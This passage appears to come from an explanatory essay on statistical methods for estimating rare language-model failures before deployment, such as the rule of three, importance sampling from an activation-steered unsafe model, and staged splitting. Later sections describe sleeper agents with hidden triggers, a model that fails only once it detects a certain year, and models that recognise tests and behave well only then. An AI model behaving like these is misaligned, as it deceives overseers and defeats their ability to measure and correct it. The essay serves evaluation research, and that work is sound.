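The floor of one failure in 200,000 messages comes from OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). It follows roughly from the sample sizes, since three of the four releases supplied about 200,000 conversations each. A behaviour exactly that rare would appear once on average in such a sample and be absent from 37% of samples.

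Suppose a developer grades $n$ independent replies and finds no failures. If each reply fails with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

The developer can rule out, with 95% confidence, any $p$ that would make a clean sample less than 5% likely. Setting $e^{-pn}=0.05$ gives the upper limit

$$p = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. (The Wilson limit used for the honeypots is slightly higher, about $3.84/n$, because it splits the 5% between the two ends of a range.) A sample of 200,000 replies with no failures therefore rules out failure rates above about one in 67,000. A model at that limit would still fail about 15,000 times in a billion replies.

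The table applies the same arithmetic to failures of different rarity.

| True failure rate | Chance that 200,000 samples miss it | Expected failures in a billion uses | Clean samples needed to rule it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | Under 0.01% | 50,000 | 60,000 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 37% | 5,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 98% | 100 | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 99.8% | 10 | 300 million |

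The third row is the difficult case. A failure with a probability of one in 10 million will almost certainly not appear in a sample of 200,000, but the developer should expect about 100 such failures in a billion uses. The bookkeeping agent that finds bank credentials belongs in the last row.

These limits also assume that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only half, the upper limit doubles. Kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed are even harder to find, because an audit may need several examples to reveal a pattern. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times among 700,000 conversations. To be confident of getting ten examples, they needed the behaviour to occur about once in 35,000 conversations, which would produce 20 examples on average. A new kind of misbehaviour slightly rarer than this could go undetected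 and still occur over 28,000 times in a billion conversations.

Developers can rule out rare failures with fewer conversations if they know where failures are likely. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for this. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 gives an agent access to credentials. If the developer replays 200,000 of these conversations and finds no failures, the upper limit on their failure rate is one in 67,000. They then contribute at most one in 67 million to the overall failure rate. Getting the same limit from a random sample would take 200 million conversations. However, this limit does not cover failures in the other 999 of every 1,000 conversations.

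### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A test usually records only whether each reply was good or bad. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled reply will show the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of one in a million can look safe in any ordinary test. But queries vary in risk, so a larger set will usually include riskier ones.

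Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows

$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ are constants that they estimate from the ten highest values in the test set. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then divides $-\ln Q$ by the same amount. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about $10^{-6}$ and the worst in 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, from 6 to 4. If this continues, it will be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test set did so more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

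The researchers tested the method on requests to Claude models for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating that takes much less computation than sampling thousands of replies.

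They also forecast how often Claude would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different background instructions. Those forecasts were fairly accurate too, but such answers may be a poor guide to what an agent does.

Jones and colleagues extrapolated at most 1,000-fold, but going from 200,000 messages to a billion is a 5,000-fold step. They think their method could extend that far, but nobody can easily check this before release.

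The method also relies on rare failures being extreme versions of behaviour that appears more weakly in the test set. This is plausible for requests that a model usually refuses, but not for a sleeper agent whose trigger is in none of the test queries. The ten highest elicitation probabilities would then reflect the model's ordinary lapses, and extending a line through them would not predict what happens when the trigger appears.

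### Sampling from an unsafe version

Measuring a small elicitation probability directly takes a great many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model. They find the average difference between the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless examples, then add this difference to its activations as it writes. The altered model gives harmful answers much more often. For each answer $y_i$, they compare the probability $p(y_i)$ that the original model would write it with the probability $q(y_i)$ that the unsafe one would. With $k$ answers, the estimate is

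$$\hat P=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,h(y_i),$$

where $h(y_i)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. This is called importance sampling. Suppose half of 500 answers from the unsafe model are harmful, and the original is on average 5,000 times less likely to write them. The estimate is then $0.5 \times 0.0002$, or one in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would probably find no harmful ones at all.

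The results matched those of ordinary sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed that a single answer can be misleading. When Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, gave its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

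The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of harm. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could. If the unsafe version fails only in one familiar way and the original can also fail in another, the estimate can miss the second, even if the formula is correct in principle.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a technique from statistical physics that doesn't require an unsafe version of the model. They repeatedly rewrite the end of a text, favouring changes that make it more unusual, then correct for this preference. So far they have used the technique to estimate how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

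### Reaching a rare failure in stages

RARETRAP, a method from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only a model's prompts and replies. It divides one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If $F_1, F_2, \dots, F_m$ are increasingly severe events, each included in the one before, then

$$P(F_m)=P(F_1)\,P(F_2\mid F_1)\cdots P(F_m\mid F_{m-1}).$$

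The researchers used it to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write a reply of at least 6,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 that produced the longest replies, all of at least 492 tokens. They made small random changes to these prompts, keeping only changes that left the reply above 492 tokens, until they had 1,000 prompts again. The longest tenth of the new replies had at least 1,022 tokens, and the longest tenth in the following round had at least 2,243. Among the prompts in the last round, 23.3% reached 6,000. The estimate is therefore

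$$0.1\times0.1\times0.1\times0.233 = 0.000233,$$

or about one in 4,300. The whole procedure took 3,700 replies. Direct sampling with the same number would have found about one such reply on average, too few for a useful estimate.

Length works well for this because a reply can be slightly too long, and the search can build on that. Eshra and colleagues tested only length and repetition. A betrayal that happens all at once has no milder versions for the search to build on, so the method would be no better than random sampling until it found the failure.

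### Training on the estimate itself

Every method so far requires somebody to produce the failure, or a milder form of it, at least once. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) asked whether researchers could estimate the probability of an output they had never seen. They call this low-probability estimation. They used very small models, with one to four layers, and counted it as a "failure" when the model's top choice for the next token was one particular word. For the words they chose, this happened between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion.

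They compared two approaches, importance sampling and activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the chosen word, then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. Activation extrapolation runs the model on ordinary inputs and uses the resulting activations to estimate how often the model would produce the word. One version splits each activation into a part that favours the word and a remainder, then recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 10,000 real activations into 100 million artificial ones, some of which may produce the word even if none of the real ones did. This version assumes that the two parts vary independently, which isn't generally true.

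Searching for inputs worked better overall. This was a disappointing result for the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did the work, because its ideas had inspired the other approach. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for the rarest words the search often finds nothing and returns an estimate of zero. The original comparison partly concealed this problem by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know.

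Parulekar and Liu apply the staged method to activations instead of prompts. Their method usually does better than the recombination method when overestimates and underestimates count equally, but recombination can do better when underestimates count much more, as they might if the failure would be catastrophic. This is because recombination tends to overestimate. They too used only small models.

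The reason for wanting such an estimate is that developers could train a model to lower it. Adversarial training is a special case of this. Let $D(x)$ be the probability of input $x$ in use, $A(x)$ the probability that an adversary proposes it, and $\ell(\theta,x)$ a loss that is high when the model fails. An estimate based on the adversary's $k$ proposals is

$$\hat L(\theta)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{D(x_i)}{A(x_i)}\,\ell(\theta,x_i).$$

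Adjusting $\theta$ to reduce $\hat L$ means training on the inputs the adversary found, with more weight on the likelier ones. If the adversary finds no failures, there is almost nothing to correct. An estimate based on activations could still be above zero in that case, and the optimiser could use its gradient to reduce it.

This would be a way around triggers that nobody can generate. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents it as a possible defence against deceptive alignment. But an estimator that is accurate before training might not stay accurate. Training rewards any change that lowers the estimate, including one that makes the estimator miss the failure, much as near-miss training taught the sleeper agents to hide their behaviour from the red team. The estimator would have to remain accurate throughout this training, which is much harder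 than being accurate on a fixed model.

### The inputs behind each estimate

All these probabilities depend on the choice of inputs. The table shows what each method assumes and the rarest events researchers have tried it on.

| Method | Assumed inputs | Rarest events tried |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | Recent conversations resemble future ones | About 1 in 200,000 messages |
| Jones and colleagues | Test queries come from the same source as queries in use | The worst query among up to 1,000 times as many as in the test |
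| Angell and colleagues | A fixed list of requests | About 1 in 10,000 answers, checked by ordinary sampling |
| RARETRAP | Artificial prompts, built from random numbers | About 1 in 4,300 prompts |
| Wu and Hilton | A precisely defined source of text | 1 in a billion inputs, on tiny models |

Small changes in the inputs can greatly alter the estimates. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective, and the probability of a harmful answer often shifted by several orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues' estimates changed by up to a factor of 100 when they used a different model to generate their artificial prompts. They say their figures are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in real use. OpenAI's forecasts were less sensitive. When the researchers replayed public ChatGPT conversations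 from 2023 and 2024 instead of recent private ones, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

The larger danger is a situation that the old inputs don't contain at all. Suppose a new situation makes up a share $w$ of future use, and the model fails in a share $f$ of such cases. If its failure rate elsewhere is still $p_{\text{old}}$, the new rate is

$$p_{\text{new}}=(1-w)\,p_{\text{old}}+w f.$$

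Suppose a developer finds no failures in a sample of 200,000 conversations and then connects the model to a payment system. If one conversation in 1,000 now involves a payment and the model mishandles 10% of those, it fails in at least one conversation in 10,000 on average. That is nearly seven times the upper limit calculated from the sample. Collecting more of the old conversations would have made the developer more confident in the wrong figure. Williams and colleagues accept that even deliberately skewed sampling may miss failures that come from new abilities or tools.

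Jones and colleagues left out adversaries who adapt to the model and deliberately change its inputs. Once an attacker starts reusing an injection that works, a one-in-a-billion input can become common within hours.

A change of date can have the same effect. In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Even a perfect estimate of its failure rate on today's conversations would be practically zero, though the model could fail in every conversation in 2032. To catch this, a developer would have to suspect that dates mattered and include the later date among the assumed inputs.

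A model that detects tests breaks the assumption even when every word of the input is realistic, because its behaviour then depends on whether it thinks the conversation is live. Suppose it always behaves well when it recognises a test, and recognises a share $a$ of them. Only the remaining $n(1-a)$ samples tell the developer anything about real use, so the rule of three becomes

$$p \le \frac{3}{n(1-a)}.$$

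With 200,000 clean samples and $a=0.0512$, the value for GPT-5.2 on the replays, the limit hardly changes, at about one in 63,000. With $a=0.96$, the value for Mythos 5.2, only 8,000 samples count, and the limit is about one in 2,700. If the model recognises every test, there is no limit, however many conversations the developer replays.

Jones and colleagues suggest measuring elicitation probabilities during live use as well, which would add new situations to the sample as they arise. This could give warning of a failure that is becoming more likely, but not of one that a trigger sets off suddenly.
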